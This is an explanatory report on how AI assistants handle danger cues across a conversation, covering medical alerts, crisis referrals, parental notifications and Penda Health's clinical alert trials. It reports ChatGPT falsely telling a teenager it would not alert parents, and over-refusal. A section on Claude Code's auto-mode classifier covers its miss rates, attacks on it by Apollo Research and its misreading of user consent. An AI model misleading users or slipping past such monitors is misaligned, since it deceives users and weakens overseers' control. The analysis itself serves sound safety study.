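The threshold formula requires a higher probability of danger for a more intrusive response, unless that response also does more good, because a mistake does more harm. A needless question takes a few seconds to answer, but nobody can take back a needless message to a parent. A needless refusal is a form of *over-refusal* (refusing or hedging a request that the assistant should have answered) and leaves the user without help.

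A more intrusive response is not always more effective. If the assistant refused to discuss ibuprofen on Thursday, the user would still have the tablets and would know less about them.

An assistant's questions to the user are easy to undervalue. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) compares ChatGPT's replies to teenagers before and after OpenAI launched a special version for them in August 2026. The Institute belongs to Common Sense Media, a US group that campaigns for sensible digital media use. Before the launch, almost every reply to a prompt that warranted a crisis referral contained a question, often a safety check such as whether the teenager felt faint. Afterwards, only 13% did. In one of the test prompts, a friend had sent the teenager a picture of a cut, said goodbye and stopped answering. The assistant needs to find out where that friend is before it can give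 the best advice.

### Accidents, distress and intent to harm

The right response also depends on which kind of combined risk the assistant has found.

| Combined risk | First response | If the danger is greater | Response to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous facts that the user hasn't connected | Adjust the answer or ask a question | Give one specific warning | Refusing to discuss the subject |
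| Growing distress | Ask how the person is | Offer a crisis service, withhold dangerous details, involve someone the user trusts | Explaining how dangerous the act would be |
| Signs of intent to harm someone else | Withhold the useful detail and try to calm the situation | Refuse and pass the case to a human reviewer | Explaining which remark aroused suspicion |

A user who is combining medicines by accident needs the missing information, so the assistant can usually be completely open.

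A silent adjustment is rarely enough for someone in distress. An answer about finding a dog a new home, for example, contains nothing dangerous to remove. The assistant could help with the dog, mention the earlier remark about being a burden and ask how the person is feeling now. If the user is giving up the dog because their landlord doesn't allow pets, they can say so and the conversation can move on. The question also gives someone who is thinking about suicide a chance to talk about it.

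The assistant also has to carry out its chosen response well, because it can recognize a crisis and still leave out something the person needs. *Large language models for late-life depression* reports that ChatGPT gave a complete crisis response in 12 of 30 cases, Gemini in 8 and the Chinese chatbot Doubao in 4.

In the case of the former partner's gym class, the assistant can decline to look up when the class ends and talk about the user's anger instead. The gym probably publishes its timetable, so withholding the time barely inconveniences an innocent user but also does little to protect the former partner. Trying to calm the user may matter more than withholding the time.

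### Is a silent change honest?

Adjusting a recommendation without telling the user can seem paternalistic. An adult may find that ibuprofen works better than paracetamol and be willing to accept a small risk, but cannot make that choice if the assistant never mentions ibuprofen. Silence can also hide mistakes. If the software has recorded a parent's lisinopril as the user's own, the user will get a second-best recommendation and have no way to find out why.

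Some users have objected to this kind of treatment. *Critics slam OpenAI's parental controls while users rage, "Treat us like adults"* describes a backlash in September 2025, when OpenAI began sending sensitive conversations to a model with stricter safeguards. Users felt ChatGPT was treating their prompts too delicately.

One reply is that every answer leaves things out. A pharmacist who recommends paracetamol doesn't list all the alternatives, and customers don't normally feel deceived. An adjustment becomes deceptive if the assistant gives a false reason for it, presents a partial answer as complete or dodges the question. Someone who asks "Can I take ibuprofen?" should get an answer about ibuprofen. The assistant can tell the angry user that it won't help find out where a former partner will be, but it shouldn't pretend that it can't find the timetable.

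This reply justifies changing the recommendation better than it justifies hiding the reason. Usually the assistant can give the reason in a few words: "Since you take lisinopril and a water tablet, paracetamol is safer for you than ibuprofen." This is technically a passive alert, but a user who skips the first half of the sentence still gets the safe recommendation. If it is actually the user's parent who takes lisinopril, the user can correct the error. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a clinical review, supports this approach by recommending that an alert show the specific patient data that triggered it.

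The assistant should therefore change a response silently only when the user wouldn't care why. If it suspects that a user is planning to hurt someone, it can say that it is withholding something without listing the clues that led to the decision.

### When to repeat a warning

Interaction checkers often repeat alerts that the same doctors have already answered. An assistant with a record of its own warnings could avoid this. The rule proposed below is based on the clinical findings but has not been tested.

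1. When the assistant gives a warning, it records the facts behind the warning, the tier of the danger and the user's answer.
2. While nothing relevant changes, it does not repeat the warning, though it still takes the danger into account in its advice.
3. If a new fact raises the risk or moves it to a higher tier, the assistant warns again and begins with what has changed.
4. Each fact in the record expires when it is no longer likely to be true. If the subject comes up after that, the assistant asks about the fact before relying on it.

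For the user with the sore back, the rule could work like this:

| Day | New fact | Response, besides answering the question |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Ibuprofen | Ask about other medicines |
| Tuesday | Lisinopril | Ask about water tablets, because taking ibuprofen with both can harm the kidneys |
| Wednesday | Diuretic | Warn about the three drugs together and suggest asking a pharmacist about another painkiller |
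| Thursday | Vomiting | Warn that the danger is now more urgent, advise stopping the ibuprofen and suggest calling a pharmacist or doctor today about pausing the other two |

If the user had answered Monday's question, the assistant could have given Wednesday's warning two days earlier. Suppose instead that the user ignores both questions but promises on Wednesday to ask a pharmacist. If the user asks about a stiff neck that evening, the assistant doesn't repeat the warning, but it also doesn't suggest ibuprofen. Thursday's vomiting is a new fact that raises the risk, so the assistant warns again.

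The assistant should give Thursday's warning even if the user had replied on Wednesday that a doctor had approved all three drugs. The doctor presumably approved them for someone who could eat and drink normally, and an approval covers only the facts it was based on.

The vomiting and the ibuprofen can expire soon after the user recovers, but the two prescriptions should stay in the record for longer.

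One weakness of the rule is that a user who never read Wednesday's warning gets no second one until something changes. If the danger is serious and the user doesn't respond to the warning, the assistant could take this as a sign that they missed it and ask whether they have found another painkiller. It would ask only once, because the user would learn to skip a daily question.

A false entry in the record could also be very harmful. If the software wrongly records that it has already warned the user, it may suppress a warning the user needs, and the user cannot report the error without knowing that a warning is missing. The record should therefore point to the warning in the conversation, so the software can check that the warning exists.

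Requests to delete the record are harder to handle. A Youth AI Safety Institute tester, playing a teenager, told ChatGPT about hearing voices and not sleeping for three days, then said it had been a joke and asked ChatGPT to forget it. ChatGPT removed the disclosures from its memory but also recommended speaking to an adult. An assistant should normally accept a correction about whose lisinopril it is, but someone with symptoms of psychosis may have reasons to take back a true statement. The company could keep a short-lived safety note despite such a request if it had told users in advance that it would. Some users would then tell the assistant less, so the exception should be narrow.

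### An automatic check in place of questions

An automatic check can replace most questions to the user, as in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. When Claude Code asked users to approve each command, most clicked through the prompts, and most testers in Anthropic's study approved a dangerous command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode in which software makes most of these decisions. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's main individual and team plans in August 2026.

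In auto mode, Claude can read and search files without a check because this changes nothing. It can also edit files within the user's project, since the user can review and undo those edits. Most other actions, such as running shell commands or fetching web pages, go to a classifier unless the user has written a narrow rule allowing them. Auto mode ignores broader rules that would allow almost any command.

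The classifier works in two stages. A fast first check gives only a yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a slower check reasons about it before deciding. Both checks receive the user's messages and Claude's commands, but not Claude's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. This prevents Claude's explanations from influencing the classifier's decision, and makes it harder for an attacker to influence it with instructions hidden in a web page.

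If the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer method, so the user often isn't interrupted. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, or stops if no user is present.

Anthropic tested the two stages on its employees' real commands and on invented attempts to steal data.

| Error | First check alone | Both checks |
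|---|---|---|
| Blocked a harmless action (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Missed a dangerous action (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Missed a data theft (1,000 invented cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second check removes about 95% of the needless blocks but misses more dangers. Its miss rate was measured on only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier, after the safety company Apollo Research attacked it with invented cases, and reports that the miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

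In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it could treat a vague request to tidy up code as permission to overwrite shared work, or one earlier approval as permission for a similar action. A medical assistant would make the same kind of mistake if it treated a doctor's approval of three drugs as still valid on a day when the patient is vomiting.

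The fallback to manual approval seems well chosen. If each harmless action had an independent 0.4% chance of being blocked, the chance that three particular harmless actions in a row would all be blocked is about 1 in 16 million. Three blocks in a row therefore suggest either that Claude keeps trying something dangerous or that the classifier is misinterpreting the task. In both cases the user probably has information that the software lacks. The limit of twenty catches problems that are more spread out, since needless blocks alone would reach it only after about 5,000 harmless actions.

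A medical assistant could borrow this design by checking each draft reply against what it knows about the user, rewriting the reply if necessary, and asking the user only if it cannot find a safe answer. It would have less control than Claude Code, which can stop a command before it runs, because it cannot stop someone from taking tablets they already have. Even for programming, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

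### Sending alerts to pharmacists

Hospitals can also spare doctors an interruption by sending the alert to someone else. *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design* (Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng, 2019) compared 22 studies that checked patients' records to see whether advice changed the prescription. Prescribers followed 39% of the advice that interrupted them in a pop-up box and 62% of the advice delivered in other ways. Only seven studies used other ways: four sent alerts to pharmacists, two sent prescribers faxes or letters, and one let prescribers start the check themselves.

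Hussain and colleagues suggest that doctors take advice more readily from a polite colleague, that asking a pharmacist fits how hospitals already divide the work, and that pharmacists remove irrelevant alerts. Staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* linked fatigue to alerts that did not fit their role.

The filtering probably matters a lot, but it makes acceptance rates hard to compare. In the Swiss paracetamol study, doctors accepted most of the pharmacist's recommendations after the pharmacist had screened out nearly all the alerts. Almost any competent filter will raise the acceptance rate if researchers count only the advice that reaches the doctor. Hussain and colleagues also compared different hospitals that had different kinds of alert, so pharmacists may not account for the whole gap.

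A pharmacist also needs time to review the alerts and a dependable way to reach the doctor, which was often missing in the kidney trial that Kane-Gill describes.

Most AI assistants have no pharmacist to review their alerts, but they can make it easier for the user to consult one. On Thursday the assistant could write a short message for the user to read to a pharmacist, listing the three medicines, when the ibuprofen started and how long the vomiting has lasted. The pharmacist would get all of these facts together even if the user didn't fully understand why they mattered.

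### Telling a friend or a parent

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that can alert someone else when an adult user is in distress. The user names one other adult, who must accept within a week. If automated systems detect a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact, and suggests ways for the user to reach out to the contact themselves. Trained staff then review the case, ideally within an hour. If they agree that the concern is serious, OpenAI briefly tells the contact that self-harm came up and suggests checking in, without sharing any details of the chat.

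This design gives the user control over who receives the alert and a chance to speak first. The reviewers filter alerts, much as the hospital pharmacist does. However, the feature protects only people who have set it up, and someone who feels like a burden may be reluctant to name anyone.

Teenagers have less control. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can receive alerts about suicide, self-harm, violence and, since August 2026, eating disorders. When Common Sense Media tested the alerts in November 2025 with explicit messages about suicide and self-harm, they took at least 24 hours to arrive, according to Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*.

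In 2026 its Youth AI Safety Institute created more than a dozen new accounts for invented teenagers and linked each to a parent's account. Testers played four characters, including a 14-year-old who asked for a suicide plan and a 16-year-old who was hiding an eating disorder. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and none led to an alert even though all contained explicit disclosures.

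OpenAI rejected the findings. According to Fried's *Not safe for kids* (2026), the company said that much of the testing happened before the accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours. In Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026), an OpenAI representative says the company uses this time to confirm the parent's identity, so that it doesn't link a teenager to the wrong adult. After that, it has committed to sending alerts within an hour.

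The Institute replied that some of its accounts had been linked for more than three hours, roughly the time OpenAI had told it to allow. It does not report how many accounts or how much longer, so OpenAI's explanation could account for many of the missing alerts, and conceivably all of them. But the testers thought the accounts were fully linked, and a parent could easily think the same. Parents who link accounts because they are already worried may get no alerts that evening. ChatGPT should tell them when the alerts start working.

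The Institute did receive four alerts during longer tests, on accounts that testers had used for weeks. Two came before the August launch, one three hours after the first crisis-level message and the other three days after. The other two came after the launch, each within an hour of such a message. The Institute infers that alerts depend more on an account's history than on the severity of a single conversation. If so, a teenager who had previously asked only about homework might disclose a crisis without setting off an alert.

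That would be a serious fault, but the test cannot prove it. The accounts that produced alerts had probably been linked for much longer, and the Institute's examples came from a paid account, while the new accounts were free. Testers could separate these explanations by linking several accounts, using them only for homework for a week, and then making one explicit disclosure.

The figure of two alerts for 450 prompts makes the system look worse than it was. Psychiatrists had judged that 251 of the prompts warranted a crisis resource, but some of these concerned conditions that the alerts don't cover, and no parent would want a separate alert for each of the others. One alert per episode is reasonable if the parent gets another when the danger increases. The alerts the Institute received didn't give the time of the conversation, and no more came as testers continued to discuss the same subjects.

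ChatGPT also told a teenager on a linked account that it would not contact their parents, although alerts were on. A user who believes this may feel betrayed when their parents get an alert and stop confiding in the assistant. A parent can also be part of the danger. The invented 14-year-old lived with an abusive father and wrote that he would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. A trained reviewer should read such a conversation before anyone alerts the father.

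Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI, as ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) notes, so it has no obvious financial reason to exaggerate the faults.

If a user may hurt somebody else, such as a former partner, the natural choice is to alert the police or the person in danger. But an assistant will rarely know how to reach a user's former partner. Bot Mutiny reported that OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, but we can't tell from that number alone how many were justified.

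### Crisis notices and concrete plans

A notice to the user can also fail to appear. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested OpenAI's health service with invented patients. In a crisis, ChatGPT Health is supposed to display a banner with a link to 988, the US suicide and crisis line. The researchers wrote 14 descriptions of patients with suicidal thoughts and varied details such as race and sex to make 16 versions of each. The banner appeared for only four of the 14 descriptions, and in none of the 160 responses to the other ten.

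In *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), a press release from the researchers' institution, Mount Sinai, senior author Girish Nadkarni calls the alerts "inverted relative to clinical risk". Someone who has thought about how they would kill themselves is usually in more immediate danger than someone who hasn't. But the banner appeared for only one of the six descriptions where the patient had identified a method, compared with three of the other eight. With so few descriptions, this difference could easily be due to chance.

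The inconsistency is harder to dismiss. One patient, aged 27, had thought about taking a lot of pills. When the description covered only his symptoms and history, the crisis-line banner appeared in all 16 responses. When the researchers added normal blood test results, it appeared in none, though ChatGPT Health still told him to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in all 32 responses. Normal blood tests are hardly evidence about whether someone will take an overdose. Their likelihood ratio should be close to 1, so adding them should have made no difference.

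The Youth AI Safety Institute found that ChatGPT missed some referrals and made others that were apparently needless. After the August launch, ChatGPT offered no hotline, professional or other medical resource in 26% of the replies that warranted one. It also offered a resource in 27 of 30 replies about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), although the Institute's experts thought none of those prompts warranted a crisis resource. Some of these may have been sensible suggestions to see a doctor, but the Institute warns that a teenager who keeps getting needless referrals may stop reading them. OpenAI told Fried that, in its own larger-scale data, hotline displays to users under 18 have increased. This could mean that ChatGPT is recognizing more crises or that it is showing the hotline to more teenagers who don't need it.

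## A tested example: graded alerts from a language model in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, uses software called AI Consult that combines most of the parts described so far. A language model checks a patient's record several times during a visit and grades any problem it finds. Researchers have measured how clinicians responded and what happened to patients. Most of the clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's supervised internship and often treat patients without a doctor to consult. They know far more than most people who ask a chatbot about ibuprofen, but they probably gain more from a second opinion than a hospital specialist would.

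### From a button to a background check

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that Penda first built decision trees into its record software. The trees, together with other quality work, raised adherence to guidelines from 40% to over 90% within a year, but they covered only some common conditions. In February 2024 Penda added the first version of AI Consult, which gave advice when a clinician clicked a button. Clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice.

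Penda's own staff reviewed 100 cases from this version and found no harmful advice in the 99 they could assess. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu et al., 2026), a panel of physicians later reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024 and found actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% of them. At that rate, the chance of finding none in 99 cases would be about 1 in 3,000, so the two reviews probably used different standards. Of the 115 harmful recommendations, 67 ended up in the final record. But in 118 visits, the risk in the clinician's first notes was completely gone from the final record.

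The version that researchers tested in 2025 needs no button. It runs in the background during every visit.

### What the model reads at each step

When a clinician finishes typing in one of five parts of the record and moves on, the software sends the record so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o, with instructions for that step.

| Part just completed | What the model reads | What it looks for |
|---|---|---|
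| Vital signs and main complaint | Age, sex, vital signs, complaint | Emergencies and missing measurements |
| Clinical notes | The above and the notes | Serious gaps and contradictions |
| Investigations | The above and the tests, with any results | Missing or needless tests |
| Diagnosis | The above and the diagnosis | A diagnosis that doesn't fit the findings |
| Treatment | The above and the medicines and referrals | Unsafe, needless or missing treatment, including major drug interactions |

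The growing record lets the model connect facts from different steps. In one case, a two-year-old had been vomiting, a blood test showed anaemia, and the clinician diagnosed bacterial tonsillitis. The model compared the diagnosis with the blood test and produced a red alert about the anaemia, and the clinician added anaemia to the diagnosis. The alert did not flag the tonsillitis diagnosis, although a test for the most common bacterial cause was negative.

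Each check is a new conversation, so the model receives the current record but not its own earlier replies. This avoids inaccurate memory notes, since the model works from the clinician's words and any correction takes effect at the next check. However, the model cannot compare its advice with what it gave five minutes ago, so it may contradict itself undetected. One clinician complained that AI Consult kept changing its approach to managing the patient, and the fresh start at each check may be part of the reason. The model also has no information about earlier visits unless the clinician mentions them in the notes.

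### Three colours, three displays

The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick. Yellow, for moderate concerns, is a passive alert, shown as a ringing bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red, for safety-critical problems, is an interruptive alert, shown in a pop-up box. There is no hard stop, because the clinician can acknowledge a red alert and carry on without changing anything.

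Penda's first design had only the red pop-ups. Penda added the yellow bell because many useful suggestions did not justify an interruption, and the green tick because clinicians were waiting to see whether an alert would appear.

A yellow alert can still lead to a serious diagnosis. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. Vyonne Njeri, the clinical officer, thought he had a cold until a yellow alert flagged his fast heart rate, with advice to check his heart. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a congenital heart defect. Njeri says that about half of the tool's advice is helpful and that the rest is seldom wrong. She may be unusual in reading the yellow alerts so carefully.

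Penda also had to work out when to run the checks. At first, it ran the model only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient, and changing it was awkward. Checking after each part of the record gives the clinician time to reconsider before explaining the plan.

### Setting thresholds with examples

AI Consult's *prompt*, the written instructions sent to the model with each record, defines the three colours for each step and gives worked examples. One example of a red alert is a four-year-old with a cough and difficulty breathing whose breathing rate is missing from the record. There is no numerical threshold to adjust, so Penda makes an alert more or less likely by rewriting a definition or adding an example.

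In early tests, the model produced too many red alerts about gaps in the patient's history. The missing details were reasonable to ask about, but recording them all would have changed the clinicians' work too much. Penda therefore made the prompt more lenient. For example, it now rules out a red alert for a missing sexual history in someone with a mild sore throat. After the launch, clinicians also received alerts about missing blood pressure readings for children, which Penda does not routinely take, and Penda fixed this too, according to OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025).

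Thresholds written in words have an advantage over a score because clinicians can read and discuss them, but the wording can conflict. The published prompt for vital signs lists a breathing complaint with no recorded breathing rate or oxygen level under yellow, but further down it lists the same omission as a trigger for red. How often each colour will appear is also hard to predict from the wording, so Penda had to find out by testing.

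Another fault, unrelated to thresholds, could trap clinicians in a loop of red alerts. If a red alert about vital signs appeared while a clinician was still typing the notes, clicking to acknowledge it counted as leaving the notes field, so the software sent the unfinished notes to the model. Serious gaps in those notes led to another red alert, and acknowledging that one could start the cycle again. Engineers broke the loop by changing the software so that acknowledging an alert no longer triggered a check.

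Slow replies were a further problem, which appeared only in real use. When many clinicians were working at once, replies arrived too late to be useful until engineers cut the average wait to under three seconds.

### Fewer errors in the 2025 study

Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics access to AI Consult from 30 January to 18 April 2025. For the other half, the software ran in shadow mode, logging alerts without showing them. The main results start from 1 March, after a month's induction.

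Korom and colleagues report a total of 39,849 visits, but their two groups, of 20,589 and 18,990, add up to 39,579. OpenAI's announcement gives the first group as 20,859, so someone probably swapped two digits. The discrepancy doesn't affect the error rates, which come from a random sample of 5,666 visits. The 108 physicians who rated these records did not know which clinicians had the tool.

Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%), or one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. These figures imply that, without the tool, the physicians found a diagnostic error in about 35% of visits and a treatment error in about 57%. UCSF's *AI-based clinical support in the real world* suggests that these unusually high rates, and a non-standard measure of diagnostic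 error, may have inflated the reductions.

A more basic problem is that the physicians judged written records. By the end of the study, clinicians with the tool were writing notes of about 600 characters, compared with 490 for the others, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. The notes probably don't account for all of it, because the share of visits with an inappropriate medicine fell from 59% to 52%. Visits also took longer, a median of 16.4 minutes instead of 13.0.

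OpenAI supplied the model, paid for the study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis and reporting. The physicians did not know which group they were rating, which guards against biased ratings, but OpenAI had an interest in the result and still helped choose what to measure and emphasize.

The study found no clear benefit to patients. In follow-up calls, which only about 39% of patients answered, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better. That difference could easily be due to chance.

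### Problems left in red

To see whether clinicians were acting on the alerts, Penda tracked the *left in red* rate, the share of visits in which the model's last check of any part of the record was still red. If a clinician corrects the problem, the next check is usually yellow or green, and the visit no longer counts toward the rate.

This is more informative than an override rate, because a clinician who clicks "will monitor" and does nothing would still leave the visit in red. But when a high rate of visits are left in red, clinicians may have missed the alerts, ignored them or had good reason to disagree. One clinician complained of red alerts about injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down.

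At first, the "left in red" rate was 35% to 40% in both groups, so showing the alerts had made little difference. Penda checked the red alerts, found them generally good, and began to promote the tool. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained it and coached clinicians weekly. Managers told clinicians their "left in red" rates and how they ranked among their peers, which surprised many of them. Coaches also asked clinicians to write their notes during the visit, because an alert about a medicine is of little use after the patient has collected it. The rate then fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others.

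Clinicians also set off fewer alerts in the first place. The share of visits in which at least one part of the record was rated red on its first check fell from 45% to 35% with the tool, and stayed between 45% and 50% without it. Clinicians probably learned both to avoid mistakes and to write notes that the model would not flag.

Some red alerts would have cleared without anyone seeing them. In the group without the tool, 45% to 50% of visits started in red but only about 40% ended in red, presumably because clinicians filled in the gaps as the visit went on. Counting every cleared alert as a success would therefore overstate what the alerts achieved.

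Reviewers judged that following the software's red alerts might have prevented two deaths. A young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after a visit in which the software logged several red alerts in shadow mode, where the clinician could not see them. An infant in the AI group with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after red alerts had recommended giving oxygen. It is unclear whether the clinician saw those alerts, because the pop-ups did not yet appear reliably.

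### Checking the colours against physicians' ratings

If the tiers work, errors should be most common in visits that end in red, less common in those that end in yellow, and least common in those that end in green. The table shows the share of visits in which physicians found an error, by the final colour for that part of the record.

| Part of the record | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
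| History | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Investigations | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

The grades are in the right order for history, diagnosis and treatment, but the physicians found errors in a third of the treatment plans that ended with a green tick, so the tick does not prove that a plan is sound. They also found errors in more than half of the yellow plans, and a clinician who never opened the bell could miss those warnings.

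For investigations, the alert colours did not indicate the risk of an error. One likely reason is that the model was prompted to give a yellow or red alert for needless tests as well as missing ones, but only missing tests could score low enough on the physicians' five-point scale to count as an error. Needless tests scored 3 or more, so a correct alert about one would look like a false alarm in this table. The figure for red alerts is also imprecise because few visits ended in red for investigations.

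### The randomized trial

Four days after the first study ended, a mostly different research team began a trial to measure the effect on patients. The team randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the design or analysis.

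The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis or death. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment, however, the estimated odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). News reports could therefore describe the same result as slightly more failures or as nearly a quarter fewer.

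The two figures can differ in direction if the groups attended different clinics. In an invented example, the alerts prevent a fifth of failures at each of two clinics.

| | Failures without alerts | Failures with alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 12 of 1,500 (0.8%) |
| Clinic B | 45 of 1,500 (3.0%) | 72 of 3,000 (2.4%) |
| Both clinics | 75 of 4,500 (1.7%) | 84 of 4,500 (1.9%) |

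The alerts help at both clinics but appear harmful when the clinics' results are combined, because most patients with alerts went to Clinic B, where failure is more common. Comparing patients within each clinic removes the distortion.

The real groups were spread very unevenly across clinics. The Pipeline clinic had 585 patients without the tool and 90 with it, while Zimmerman had 401 without and 1,088 with. The adjusted analysis accounts for differences between clinics and between clinicians, so it gives the better estimate. Its estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker support than it sounds because the method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average.

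The interval for even the better estimate ranges from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher, so the trial does not show whether the tool helps patients. The studies so far are too small to answer that question, as are those of conventional interaction alerts.

The researchers designed the trial to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%. That is a large effect to expect from an alert, since many patients recover whatever the clinician does and others get worse despite good care. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5% would take more than 30,000 patients, by a rough calculation using the trial's assumptions. Deaths and hospital admissions were even rarer, affecting 14 patients with the tool and 17 without. Simulations suggested that detecting a modest difference in these events would take more than 100,000 patients, and the team decided not to extend the trial.

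The trial confirmed that the records improved. Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis or the treatment plan were about 70% higher with the tool. Specific treatments changed less. Clinicians prescribed antibiotics to 76% of feverish patients with the tool and 79% without it, and the trial found no clear difference in the treatment of high blood pressure or malnutrition. Some of these groups were small, but this pattern is what we'd expect if part of the improvement was in how clinicians wrote the records.

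The same panel judged 92% of 1,000 red alerts mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed 20% of the alerts fully, 57% partly and 23% not at all.

### Alerts or coaching?

Penda coached only the clinicians who had the tool, so the main results of the 2025 study measure the combined effect of alerts and coaching. The induction month gives some idea of the alerts' effect with initial training but no active coaching.

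| Errors in | Reduction in the induction month | Reduction in the main period |
|---|---|---|
| History | 17% (5% to 27%) | 32% (22% to 41%) |
| Investigations | 14% (3% to 24%) | 10% (1% to 19%) |
| Diagnosis | 6% (−6% to 17%) | 16% (7% to 24%) |
| Treatment | 4% (−3% to 11%) | 13% (7% to 18%) |

Without coaching, the alerts seem to have improved history-taking and the choice of tests, but there is no clear evidence that they reduced errors in diagnosis or treatment. Korom and colleagues credit active coaching for much of the later improvement. The steep fall in the "left in red" rate supports this, since good alerts had been appearing for weeks with little effect on that rate.

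However, at about the same time, engineers made the software faster and its alerts more reliable, Penda improved the prompt, and clinicians got used to the tool. The intervals for the two periods also overlap, and the differences for diagnosis and treatment could be due to chance. Coaching may not work equally well for everyone, since the clinicians who left the most visits in red had slipped back by the end.

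The later trial added no incentives to use the tool, but it still may not have isolated the effect of the alerts. It took place in the same clinics just after the coaching, and many of its clinicians had probably been in the earlier study. Some of those working without the tool may have already learned from it, which would make the tool look less effective than it is.

A cleaner test would assign clinicians to alerts, coaching, both or neither. The coaching-only group could still receive feedback on their own mistakes, because shadow mode records the alerts they would have seen. The effect of alerts without coaching matters for AI assistants, because their users have no manager to tell them that they ignore more warnings than their colleagues do. The modest first-month results are probably a better guide for these assistants than the headline figures.

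## Training a model to use earlier messages without overreacting

Penda adjusted its alerts by rewriting the instructions it sent to the model. A model's developer can also train it to behave differently by writing down what it should do and rewarding answers that comply.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI acknowledges that the models in its products don't fully meet this target yet. Going by OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, updates in December 2025 and August 2026 mostly concerned other matters, such as teenagers and false premises.

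Under several rules, a model's answer depends on context. If a user writes that they have lost their job, can't pay the rent and want to know where to buy a rope, the model should express concern and mention a crisis line instead of naming a hardware store. If a user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb, the model can do the geometry, but it should refuse if the user adds that they want to buy enough explosives to build one. In both examples, the worrying fact and the request are in the same message. The model's task is harder when the user mentioned losing their job three days before asking about the rope.

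Other rules discourage needless caution. In one example, a user on a video call walks away from a lit stove. The model should say nothing at first, because a warning would be premature, and speak up only when dark smoke rises from the pan. OpenAI also warns that asking people to confirm trivial actions could get them into the habit of confirming everything. A model should never ask about a user's intentions in order to decide whether to refuse, but it can ask about other medicines, because it needs the answer to give good advice.

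The rule on medical questions is harder to reconcile with this. It calls for a concise disclaimer that the model is not a professional, a recommendation to seek qualified help when appropriate, or both. If a model followed it in every answer, the user with the sore back would keep getting the sort of closing line that people learn to skip. A specific warning, when there is one to give, would be more useful there.

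OpenAI also says that when a model can't tell whether the user has changed the subject, it should lean towards assuming that the earlier context still matters, taking into account how much time has passed. This rule is about which instructions to follow, and it would work poorly for signs of danger because the model would tend to treat old distress as current.

### Rewarding safe answers instead of refusals

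Until 2025, OpenAI mostly trained its models either to comply with a request or to refuse it, depending on what the user seemed to intend. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can go wrong. When asked how to ignite a pyrotechnic charge from a distance, the o3 model answered in full if the request read like an engineering problem and refused if the wording sounded more suspicious, although both requests were for the same information.

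Their alternative, safe-completion training, judges the answer instead of the user. It has two stages.

Developers first give a model a request and the relevant safety policy, and the model writes out its reasoning and an answer. Another model discards unsafe answers. The developers then train a new model to produce the remaining reasoning and answers from the request alone, so it learns to apply the policy without seeing it. The new model learns to choose between answering directly, giving only general guidance, and refusing with an explanation and an alternative.

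In the second stage, the model practises on requests and receives a reward for each answer:

*r* = *h* × *s*

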